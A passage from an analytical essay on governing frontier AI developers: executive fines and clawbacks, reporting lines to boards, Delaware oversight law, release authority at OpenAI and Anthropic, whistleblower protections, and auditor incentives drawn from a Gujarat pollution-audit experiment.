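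The threat of a clawback can also discourage employees from raising safety concerns. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company released former employees from the agreements. The threat may still have kept some of them quiet about safety. A safety clawback should therefore apply to the managers who make the decisions, with an explicit exception for anyone who reports a problem.

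### Fines on the managers themselves

If the system costs $500 million, refusing it saves the owners $348 million, so a board that serves only the owners will not use pay or clawbacks to make a chief executive install it. A regulator that wants the system for the public's sake could instead fine the chief executive personally.

Suppose a hired chief executive owns 0.1 per cent of a developer worth $100 billion, and the regulator will fine the executive $10 million if they refuse to install the system and an incident follows. With a 3 per cent chance of an incident each year for five years, the expected fine is worth about $1.1 million today. The executive's share of the owners' gain from refusing is about $350,000, so the executive does better by installing the system.

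Shareholders could try to undo the fine's effect by giving the chief executive more shares. The chief executive would need to own about 0.33 per cent of the company before their part of the $348 million exceeded the expected fine. The extra shares would be worth about $226 million. This would be very expensive unless the shares replaced other pay, because shareholders would have to give the chief executive a stake in the whole company to give them a stake in one decision.

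Simply promising to pay the fine would cost the shareholders an expected $1.1 million. *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs* summarises a model that leads to the same point. Fines on managers can deter misconduct, but companies can cheaply offset them with cash or insurance, so the law should limit both forms of compensation. British financial regulators already forbid firms to pay the fines that regulators impose on employees, or to insure against them.

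Regulators seldom fine individuals in proportion to what is at stake. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many were locked out of their accounts. That decision resembles releasing an AI model before its tests are complete. A regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer about £82,000 for failing to check properly that a supplier was ready, a small sum beside the bank's own fine of nearly £49 million. American regulators went further with Stumpf, who agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5 million and never to work in banking again.

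Even a fine of that size might not deter someone who owns a large stake in an AI developer. A chief executive who owns one per cent of the shares and keeps them gains about $3.5 million by refusing the $500 million system. The fine would have to exceed about $31 million to outweigh that gain, and would have to be larger still if the chief executive doubted that the regulator could prove who had made the decision.

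## Getting bad news to the board and giving it power to act

Directors can insist on the three-week test, or withhold a bonus from the manager who dropped it, only if somebody tells them about the early result. In the opening case, one tester gets that result ten days before the release. It then has to pass through several people to reach the board, and it makes those ten days harder for most of them.

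A bad test result can get lost on its way to the board even if nobody lies. The tester might write that the model broke into three of ten practice systems without help. The team lead, who knows that those three were easy, reports early signs of hacking ability that need more work. The head of safety tells the release meeting that one item is still open, and the directors' papers describe testing as on track. Each person could defend their summary, but the directors see nothing that would make them ask a question.

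| Hand-off | How the finding can stop or soften | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tester to team lead | The lead wants a second run before reporting it, and there is no time for one | Testers file raw results where the board's safety committee can read them |
| Team lead to head of safety | The lead averages it with better results | Results above an agreed level go up unedited |
| Head of safety to chief executive | The head of safety fears for their job or budget | The chief executive cannot dismiss the head of safety alone |
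| Chief executive to safety committee | The chief executive treats it as a matter for managers | The head of safety reports to the committee directly |
| Safety committee to full board | The committee next meets after the release | A formal objection holds the release until the committee answers |

Suppose each of the five hand-offs has an 80 per cent chance of passing the finding on intact. The finding then reaches the full board intact only 33 per cent of the time. If the head of safety reports straight to a committee that can act by itself, only three hand-offs remain and the chance rises to 51 per cent.

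A direct reporting line needs regular meetings on fixed dates, without other executives in the room. If the head of safety has to ask for a meeting with the committee, the chief executive will infer that something is wrong, and a cautious person will put off asking. Between meetings, the committee must be able to decide quickly. If three weeks of delay costs the developer $60 million, a committee that answers an objection within two days costs it about $6 million each time, so directors can afford to hear some objections that turn out to be mistaken.

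Under European banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without the approval of the board members who supervise its executives. A similar rule for an AI developer's head of safety should also cover pay, staff and computing power, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss someone may still be able to take away their team. But the board may then keep a poor head of safety for too long, and colleagues may stop confiding in a person they regard as the board's informant.

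Outsiders have trouble telling whether a reorganisation weakens a safety team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which checked models for severe risks, and moved senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts could describe the same change. A director would want to know whom Jain reports to, and whether she can reach the foundation's safety committee without going through that person.

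A written record of refused requests helps with the other weak points. For each refusal, it should give the date, what the safety team asked for, who refused and why. Armour and colleagues point out that prosecutors struggle to prove what any one executive knew, because knowledge is spread across a company, sometimes deliberately. If managers have to sign their refusals, they cannot later claim that they never heard the requests.

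Managers have reason to dislike such a record because it could help someone sue the company, so the board will probably have to demand it. The board also needs a rule about what to read, because a large developer may refuse hundreds of small requests each quarter. Directors could look at the five largest and at every refusal in the month before a release, and have someone outside management check a few of the rest.

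### What a chief executive with an AI adviser tells the board

Directors often hear about a problem because the chief executive wants help with it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, studies what happens to these conversations when the chief executive can ask a capable AI instead. It uses a mathematical model and does not test the results with data.

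In the model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and has to judge whether it is worth doing. This problem's difficulty and the chief executive's knowledge are random numbers between 0 and 1. If knowledge is at least as high as difficulty, the chief executive solves the problem alone. Otherwise the chief executive can ask the board, which can solve any problem but has less time for compliance work while it helps.

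Asking is risky because it suggests to the board that the chief executive isn't very able and that a replacement might do better. Owners who want the chief executive to ask anyway choose a somewhat friendly board, one that will sometimes keep the chief executive even when a better candidate is available.

With an AI adviser, the chief executive can get help without revealing anything. An AI that could solve 90 per cent of all problems by itself could solve 81 per cent of the problems the chief executive cannot solve, which are harder than average. A chief executive who fears dismissal then has much less reason to consult the board. The owners respond by making the board even friendlier. The chief executive becomes harder to remove and accepts lower pay for the safer job, and the firm loses value.

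The firm does gain if the AI mainly makes the chief executive better at their own work, though the board becomes friendlier then too. Giving directors AI as well reduces these effects, but reverses them only if AI helps directors considerably more than it helps the chief executive.

A friendlier board would be a poor remedy for skimping. It might hear about more of the problems that puzzle the chief executive, but it would dismiss fewer managers who skip tests. A chief executive who has already decided to skip the three-week test isn't looking for advice, so a friendlier board still wouldn't learn of the early result. The model has one director and no head of safety, so the board can help only if the chief executive asks. If Ferreira and Li are right that chief executives will consult their boards less, a reporting line that does not depend on the chief executive becomes more valuable.

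### The duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware company have a legal duty to make sure that bad news can reach them. Armour and colleagues explain that Delaware courts once let directors trust their subordinates until something made them suspicious. In 1996 a judge, William Allen, required more in a case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Allen wrote that a board must make sure the company has a system that gives directors timely and accurate information about its business and its compliance with the law.

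Shareholders who sue over this duty have to show either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, which in practice means that they knew they were failing in their duty, so even serious carelessness is not enough.

Armour and colleagues read this as asking whether the directors made any effort at all. Courts deliberately let the board decide how much effort and money to spend. Directors who listened to the case for the $100 million system for an hour and then refused it would almost certainly win in court, and so would directors who approved a tenth of the sum. But directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even if the expected fines are smaller than the profit.

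Procedural rules make these suits even harder. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must usually persuade the court that the directors cannot fairly decide whether the company should sue. They need specific facts to do this, before they can question witnesses or search emails. They may ask the company for records first, but since Delaware changed its law in 2025 they usually receive only formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

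In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), gaps in those documents helped the shareholders. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its staff. Managers had seen positive tests for listeria before the outbreak, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

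Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, the court treated food safety as "mission critical". It also did not accept that regulators' routine inspections could replace board oversight. A developer that sells only AI models is in a similar position. Its directors would find it hard to explain board minutes that recorded no discussion of the harm its models might do.

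The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds. The parties settled within months for $237.5 million.

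Insurers paid that sum to Boeing, so the directors paid nothing themselves. It was only about 1 per cent of the $20 billion or more that the crashes cost the company. The settlement's other terms may have mattered more to safety, because Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsman's office for employees who certify its aircraft.

A later case about SolarWinds, which sells network software, had a different result. Hackers used one of the company's updates to enter its customers' systems, including those of American government agencies. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the 26 months before the attack became public. A Delaware judge dismissed their suit in 2022. The company had assigned oversight of cybersecurity to committees, and the judge regarded their failure to report to the full board as a sign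 of a poor reporting system rather than bad faith. He also noted that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. This matters for AI because a model can do great harm without its developer having broken a law. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, narrows this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Directors who never ask whether the company follows its framework may now be neglecting a legal duty as well as a business risk.

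In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that managers who are officers have a similar duty within their own areas, which includes passing serious warnings upwards. A head of product who deliberately concealed the early result might therefore be liable. xAI's parent, SpaceX, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules do not directly govern its board.

A board can stay out of court with little effort by creating a committee, putting safety on its agenda and keeping minutes. Even a committee created for this reason is useful if it meets regularly, because it gives the head of safety someone to tell bad news to. Whether its members then act depends partly on what they stand to gain.

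### Paying directors in shares

Companies once paid directors a modest fixed fee, and critics in the 1990s complained that this gave them no reason to work hard. Paying directors partly in shares was meant to fix this. By 2016 outside directors of large American companies typically received about $250,000 a year, roughly 60 per cent of it in shares, according to a survey that Armour and colleagues cite. Technology companies paid about 70 per cent in shares and financial companies 47 per cent.

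Armour and colleagues argue that paying directors in stock weakens their oversight of compliance for the same reason that it makes managers short-sighted. Directors usually sell their shares about a year after leaving the board, so a penalty imposed after that costs them nothing. They may therefore encourage the managers they are supposed to restrain.

A single safety measure has little effect on the value of a director's shares. A director who has received $150,000 of shares a year for six years holds $900,000 worth if the price has not moved. At a developer worth $100 billion, refusing the $100 million system costs the owners $52 million, of which the director bears less than $500. A director who sells after two years gains under $300 by refusing. Nobody would neglect a duty for such small sums, and fear of annoying the chief executive and losing a pleasant $250,000 post is probably a stronger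 motive.

The argument is stronger when a decision moves the share price. If the new model is likely to raise the price by 5 per cent, releasing it before the director sells is worth $45,000 to them. Armour and colleagues cite research by the finance professor David Yermack on large companies in the 1990s, which also counted the effect of a company's performance on directors' other board seats. A typical swing in the share price changed a director's expected wealth by about $285,000. Members of a safety committee receive little to offset this. Even for the hard work of chairing an audit committee, large companies that paid an annual fee for membership typically added only about $25,000.

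### Taking some of it back

Armour and colleagues propose that directors should lose part of their share pay if a serious compliance failure comes to light and they did too little to prevent it. The amount would be proportional to the shareholders' loss and capped at what the director had earned in shares. If a failure cut the share price by 20 per cent after the director in the example had sold, the director might repay 20 per cent of $900,000, or $180,000, which is about what they would have lost by keeping the shares.

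Legislators could require this, courts could develop the duty of oversight in that direction, or prosecutors could make it a condition of agreeing not to take a company to trial. Armour and colleagues prefer a company by-law that sends disputes to arbitration or a similar process instead of a court. Shareholders could also refuse to approve directors' share awards until the company adopts such a rule. But at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold about half of the general votes or more, so outside shareholders could hardly force these companies to adopt one.

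One objection is that good candidates would refuse to serve. The cap partly addresses this objection, because a director could lose only money that came from the company. But a well-known scientist who would be useful on a safety committee may care more about a public finding of failure than about losing $180,000. Armour and colleagues consider that publicity an advantage, because they think the public should see somebody answer for a failure.

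Hindsight is a harder problem, because warning signs look obvious after a model escapes, and an arbitrator may blame directors who made a reasonable decision. Directors who expect this might approve every safety request, or hire consultants to write reports that protect the board more than the public. The cap limits this temptation too but doesn't remove it. The rule would also need to forbid the company from insuring directors against the repayment, or they would be no more exposed than Boeing's directors were.

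Under the duty of oversight, directors who receive no warnings are fairly safe from liability as long as a reporting system exists. The proposal would improve on this by making a clawback depend on the quality of their oversight, so ignorance would be more expensive for them. But because the clawback follows shareholders' losses, it gives directors no reason to approve the $500 million version of the system, which costs shareholders more than it saves them.

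A company can make smaller changes without waiting for any of this. It could pay members of its safety committee only in cash, or make them keep their shares for several years after they leave.

### Who can stop a release

A board that hears about the early result in time still needs the power to hold the model back. OpenAI has described this power more clearly than Anthropic has.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place, makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still demand changes to safety procedures or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

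That last power is important because managers write the thresholds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains them, much of which dates from 2023. A looser framework would make it easier for a model to pass but would not reduce the committee's authority. The weakness is that the committee may not know when to use that authority. If the advisory group's doubts reach only Altman, the committee will have no reason to halt a release, even though it legally can.

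Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report on KSL.com. Narasimhan's experience may be useful because drug companies are used to holding back products until trials are complete. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes a committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. According to the prospectus, a team also examines each model before release for abilities that could help hackers, and the company decides case by case whether to delay or restrict it. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board.

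Sharma explains that under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. Jared Kaplan, a founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. When founders hold both positions, each decision-maker has about $20 billion in the company's shares.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
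|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Its Frontier Red Team, on hacking |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a stand-in | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| When others must approve | No routine approval outside management | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose |
| Who can halt a release that managers have approved | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board through its general authority, with no explicit rule for releases |

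Anthropic's rule about approval by the board and the trust could influence how managers argue. Suppose they think a model is somewhat dangerous but adds little to the danger from rivals' models. They need approval from both bodies if they write this down, but can decide alone, and more quickly, if they write that the company's safeguards are adequate by themselves. Someone other than the chief executive should therefore check which argument the decision really depends on.

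Outside shareholders can rarely enforce the trust's agreement with the company. Sharma reports that to sue, they must hold at least 10 per cent of the votes, not counting the trustees' and founders' special holdings, for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. Even if only half of Anthropic's shares carried votes, a tenth of those would cost about $70 billion at the listing price.

Sharma recommends that boards also decide how a pause may be overridden. Whoever overrides it should be named, with their reasons, before the release. He also recommends that the finance chief calculate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and pay before the board approves a launch. At the same rate as the $60 million cost of three weeks, 90 days would cost about $257 million, and perhaps much more if a rival launched in the meantime. Without such an estimate, a board may learn too late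 that the company cannot afford the pause it promised.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to build part of this system. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control, from monitoring models to a committee of independent directors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* cites a White House statement that officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December.

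| Layer | What the company should have | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | A process announced by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
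| 4 | An independent board committee that receives reports from the people in the other layers | A first review of compliance by 31 January 2027, which companies "will aim" to hold |

The fourth layer comes closest to the direct reporting line that the three-week test needs. The internal team and the auditor report to the directors, who are supposed to make sure managers fix the problems reported to them. However, the published terms neither give the committee power to stop a release nor protect the head of the internal team from dismissal. A chief executive could therefore comply with all four layers and still launch on the first of the month.

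The accord is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it carries no penalties, no federal agency supervises it, and it doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) explains that a separate government group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is due around the start of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

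A company that advertises its compliance with the accord and then ignores its own committee could still face claims that it misled investors or customers. The accord's effect on directors' duty of oversight is mixed. Regular reports make it harder for directors to say that nobody warned them, but a committee that meets and takes minutes gives them evidence of the modest effort that courts require.

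An investor could test the accord early in 2027 by asking each company for the date of the committee's first meeting, the names of the people who reported to it without the chief executive present, and one problem that managers fixed as a result.

### Employees who speak up

When official channels fail, the board or the public may still learn of a problem from an employee. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, 7 per cent. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed about 13 per cent.

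In 82 per cent of the cases where an employee whistleblower's name became known, the employee said that the company had fired them or changed their duties, or that they had left under pressure. Financial rewards made employees more likely to come forward. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, usually between 15 and 30 per cent. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

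The study covers only discovered frauds, and a fraud is easier to recognise than a test that was too short. Even so, safety staff at an AI developer may be the only people outside management who know that a test was dropped. They also have a lot to lose. An engineer who expects to lose $3 million in unvested shares by speaking up would need a 30 per cent chance of a $10 million reward to break even.

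No American law offers a reward specifically for reporting dangerous AI. The SEC pays people who report breaches of securities law between 10 and 30 per cent of large penalties, which may help if a developer has misled investors about its safety work. A $10 million reward would require a penalty of at least $33 million.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking developers to drop such agreements and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

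California's SB 53 made part of this request law. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

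Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They have to update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any executive accused in the report. This gives the board a source of bad news that the chief executive does not control. But a quarterly summary would arrive too late for a release ten days away, so the board would find out in time only if the company forwarded urgent reports immediately.

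The tester in the opening case would probably count as a protected employee under SB 53, but after one early result the danger might not be specific enough for the law to protect a report about it. If the company's published framework promised the test, the tester could report a breach of the framework instead. The person who assigns the chips might be the first to know that the test has lost its computing time, but SB 53 probably doesn't protect them because assessing safety is not their job. The law doesn't cover reports to journalists either.

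The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group, including contractors, who do much of the outside testing. It would cover reports of security weaknesses as well as breaches of law. An employee whom a company punished for reporting could ask for their job back and double the lost pay, and could not sign those rights away in a contract.

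Some employees resign instead. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Jan Leike left OpenAI, criticised its priorities and joined Anthropic in the same month, and that Altman acknowledged OpenAI had more to do. ETV Bharat reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's safety leader Johannes Heidecke, ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and chief futurist Joshua Achiam were among those who had recently left. Commercial executives were leaving too, so the departures do not by themselves point to a dispute over safety.

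Resignations can put pressure on managers when skilled staff are hard to replace. Staff can also use that pressure against a board, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they threatened to quit after the directors fired the chief executive. But each resignation removes someone who might have objected to the next release. A board can learn something from a departure if a member of the safety committee interviews everyone who leaves a safety team, without managers present, and the company confirms in writing that nothing they say will affect their shares.

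## Choosing an auditor and making its findings count

Even a board with good reporting lines can be misled about a safety measure. Suppose the chief executive tells directors and investors that the developer has installed the $100 million system, but engineers have connected it to only a small part of the company's work. An outside auditor who inspects the system can discover this. An auditor can also help an honest manager, because investors may pay more for safeguards they cannot see if someone they trust has checked them. The chief executive who plans to sell after two years needs buyers to credit only 37 per cent of the system's later savings.

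### How likely the auditor must be to catch a false claim

If a manager owns 0.5 per cent of the firm, plans to sell after two years and secretly skips the system, the firm keeps $100 million but gives up about $69 million of expected savings before the sale. The manager's share of the difference is about $153,000. Skipping is no longer profitable for the manager once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds that sum.

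| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed to deter the manager |
|---|---|
| 5% | $3.06m |
| 10% | $1.53m |
| 25% | $612,000 |
| 50% | $306,000 |
| 90% | $170,000 |

A manager is penalised only if the auditor finds the gap and reports it, and somebody then acts on the report. If the chances of these steps are 80, 50 and 50 per cent, the overall chance of a penalty is only 20 per cent, so the penalty must exceed $765,000. A more skilful auditor could at best raise the chance of finding the gap to 100 per cent, which would raise the overall chance to 25 per cent. An auditor who reported everything it found would raise the overall chance to 40 per cent.

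Auditors also accuse innocent people, which weakens deterrence. If they catch 10 per cent of real gaps but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of managers who did install the system, skipping it raises the chance of a penalty by only 5 percentage points. The penalty would then have to be $3.06 million instead of $1.53 million to deter skipping.

A fall in the share price can provide part of the penalty. Suppose buyers believe the claim and pay a price that reflects all $82 million of the savings expected after the manager sells. The manager's part of that is about $411,000, and a finding published before the sale would eliminate it. A 37 per cent chance of such a finding would then be enough to deter the manager without any fine. If the price reflected only half of the later savings, the chance would have to be 74 per cent.

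A developer that volunteers for an audit may look worried, like the high-risk firm in Armour and colleagues' example that spends openly on compliance. If every developer must have an audit, hiring an auditor reveals nothing about the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that without audits a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the point holds for any quality that buyers cannot check.

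### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 a court had required highly polluting plants to send the regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify those who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

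The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
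4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent did. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the limit, between three-quarters of it and the full amount, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

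The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, gives the fall as 28 per cent. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The regulator mostly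 kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant that cannot choose its auditor can still bribe the one it is assigned, unless somebody repeats the readings.

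Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the study, reports that four years later the regulator still had nobody repeating readings on site. Officials checked the paperwork themselves. The permanent system lacks the check that made bribery risky in the experiment, so the experiment does not show how well that system works.

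### What an AI audit could copy

A regulator could keep a list of approved AI auditors, remove any with a conflict of interest, and assign one to each developer at random. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors. A second team could repeat some of each auditor's tests without warning.

Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be much harder to copy. In Gujarat, two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, whereas teams testing a model's hacking ability may get very different results, even if both are competent, because one had a better idea or more time. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A regulator could do this by planting known faults in a copy of a model, or in its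 monitoring system, before the auditors arrive.

An auditor who found six of ten planted faults would have shown some skill, but with so few faults the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The penalty needed to deter the manager with 0.5 per cent of the firm would be $588,000 at the lower rate and $174,000 at the higher one. Planted faults would also need to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next real one will look like.

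The number of firms matters too. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of frontier developers exist. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer works, so randomly assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. Random assignment every three or four years would still stop a developer from choosing a sympathetic auditor.

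### Who selects the auditor, and who pays

Developers currently choose most of their own outside testers. When a test uses confidential information, they can also strongly influence its timing, its scope and what the testers publish, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some testers take no money from developers but still depend on them for access. A tester who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one.

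Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of how financial auditing can fail when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

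Even without a law, a board can have its safety committee, rather than the chief executive, choose the auditor, agree a fee for several years in advance, and require a public explanation if either side ends the contract early. American listed companies already give their audit committees similar authority over financial auditors. The contract should also bar the auditor's staff from taking jobs at the developer for a year or two after the audit.

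This helps the owners control their managers, but it does less for the public. Directors who serve the shareholders may want a lenient auditor, because a clean report supports the share price, accurate or not. If the $500 million version of the system is best for society, neither the chief executive nor the board gains from an auditor who asks why the developer did not buy it. Even a well-run board cannot address this problem, but a common fund and an outside body that assigns auditors would.

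### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how paying auditors for every danger they find can backfire. In the model, the government requires each AI company to use an auditor but cannot tell good auditors from bad. Good auditors spend more and catch some unsafe companies, while bad ones catch none. The companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to develop their AI safely.

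A flat payment to every auditor does not help, because a bad auditor collects it at lower cost. Paying auditors for catching unsafe companies can also fail, because good audits may deter companies from being unsafe. Suppose a good audit costs $1 million more than a bad one, and the government pays $5 million for each unsafe company caught. A good auditor who catches unsafe companies 60 per cent of the time expects a reward of $3 million for auditing one. But if the company expects a good audit and behaves safely, the auditor earns no reward and loses the extra $1 million. Auditors then stop investing in good audits, and companies go back to being unsafe.

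Bova et al. recommend "Vigilant Incentives", which pay auditors every time except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same figures, a good auditor of a safe company receives $5 million and has $4 million left after the extra cost. A bad auditor of an unsafe company also receives $5 million, unless the government discovers the failure. A good auditor earns more than a bad one, on average, if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent.

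That chance is the scheme's weak point, because auditors can be careless for years if a missed danger comes to light only when it causes a disaster. The government therefore needs to repeat some checks or plant faults itself to test the auditors. The model also starts with 50 AI companies, and Bova et al. found that the incentives help less when there are only about ten, which is closer to the number of frontier developers. They also warn that strong incentives for auditors can slow companies down needlessly where the risk is low. The result is theoretical, and nobody has tried the scheme on real AI auditors.

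### What access the auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with its safety filters on or off, and a small number of internal documents | Yes |
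| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, records of decisions and computing power, and staff in several departments | A near-term goal |
| 3: high | Several years | The model's full inner workings, and any other area that causes concern | Not yet |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to uncover active deception | Not yet |

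They recommend level one for frontier AI in general and level two for the companies closest to the state of the art. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach level one.

Level one is too shallow to find skimping. In the opening case, a level-one auditor could test the new model and might even discover its hacking ability, but would probably not learn that the developer's own team had asked for three more weeks. At level two, the auditor could compare the chips the team requested with the chips it received, find out who refused the request, and ask the testers privately whether they had finished.

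Brundage and colleagues say that audits at levels one and two can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, which is what the manager in the deterrence calculation is attempting. To deceive a level-two auditor, the manager would still have to falsify records and rely on several engineers to keep quiet, which is harder than misleading an auditor who sees only the finished model.

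Developers have good reason to worry about letting outsiders see trade secrets or model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality. If a developer still refuses access to something, the auditor should say so in the report, because what the auditor couldn't examine may be what an investor most needs to know about.

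### Models, practices or governance

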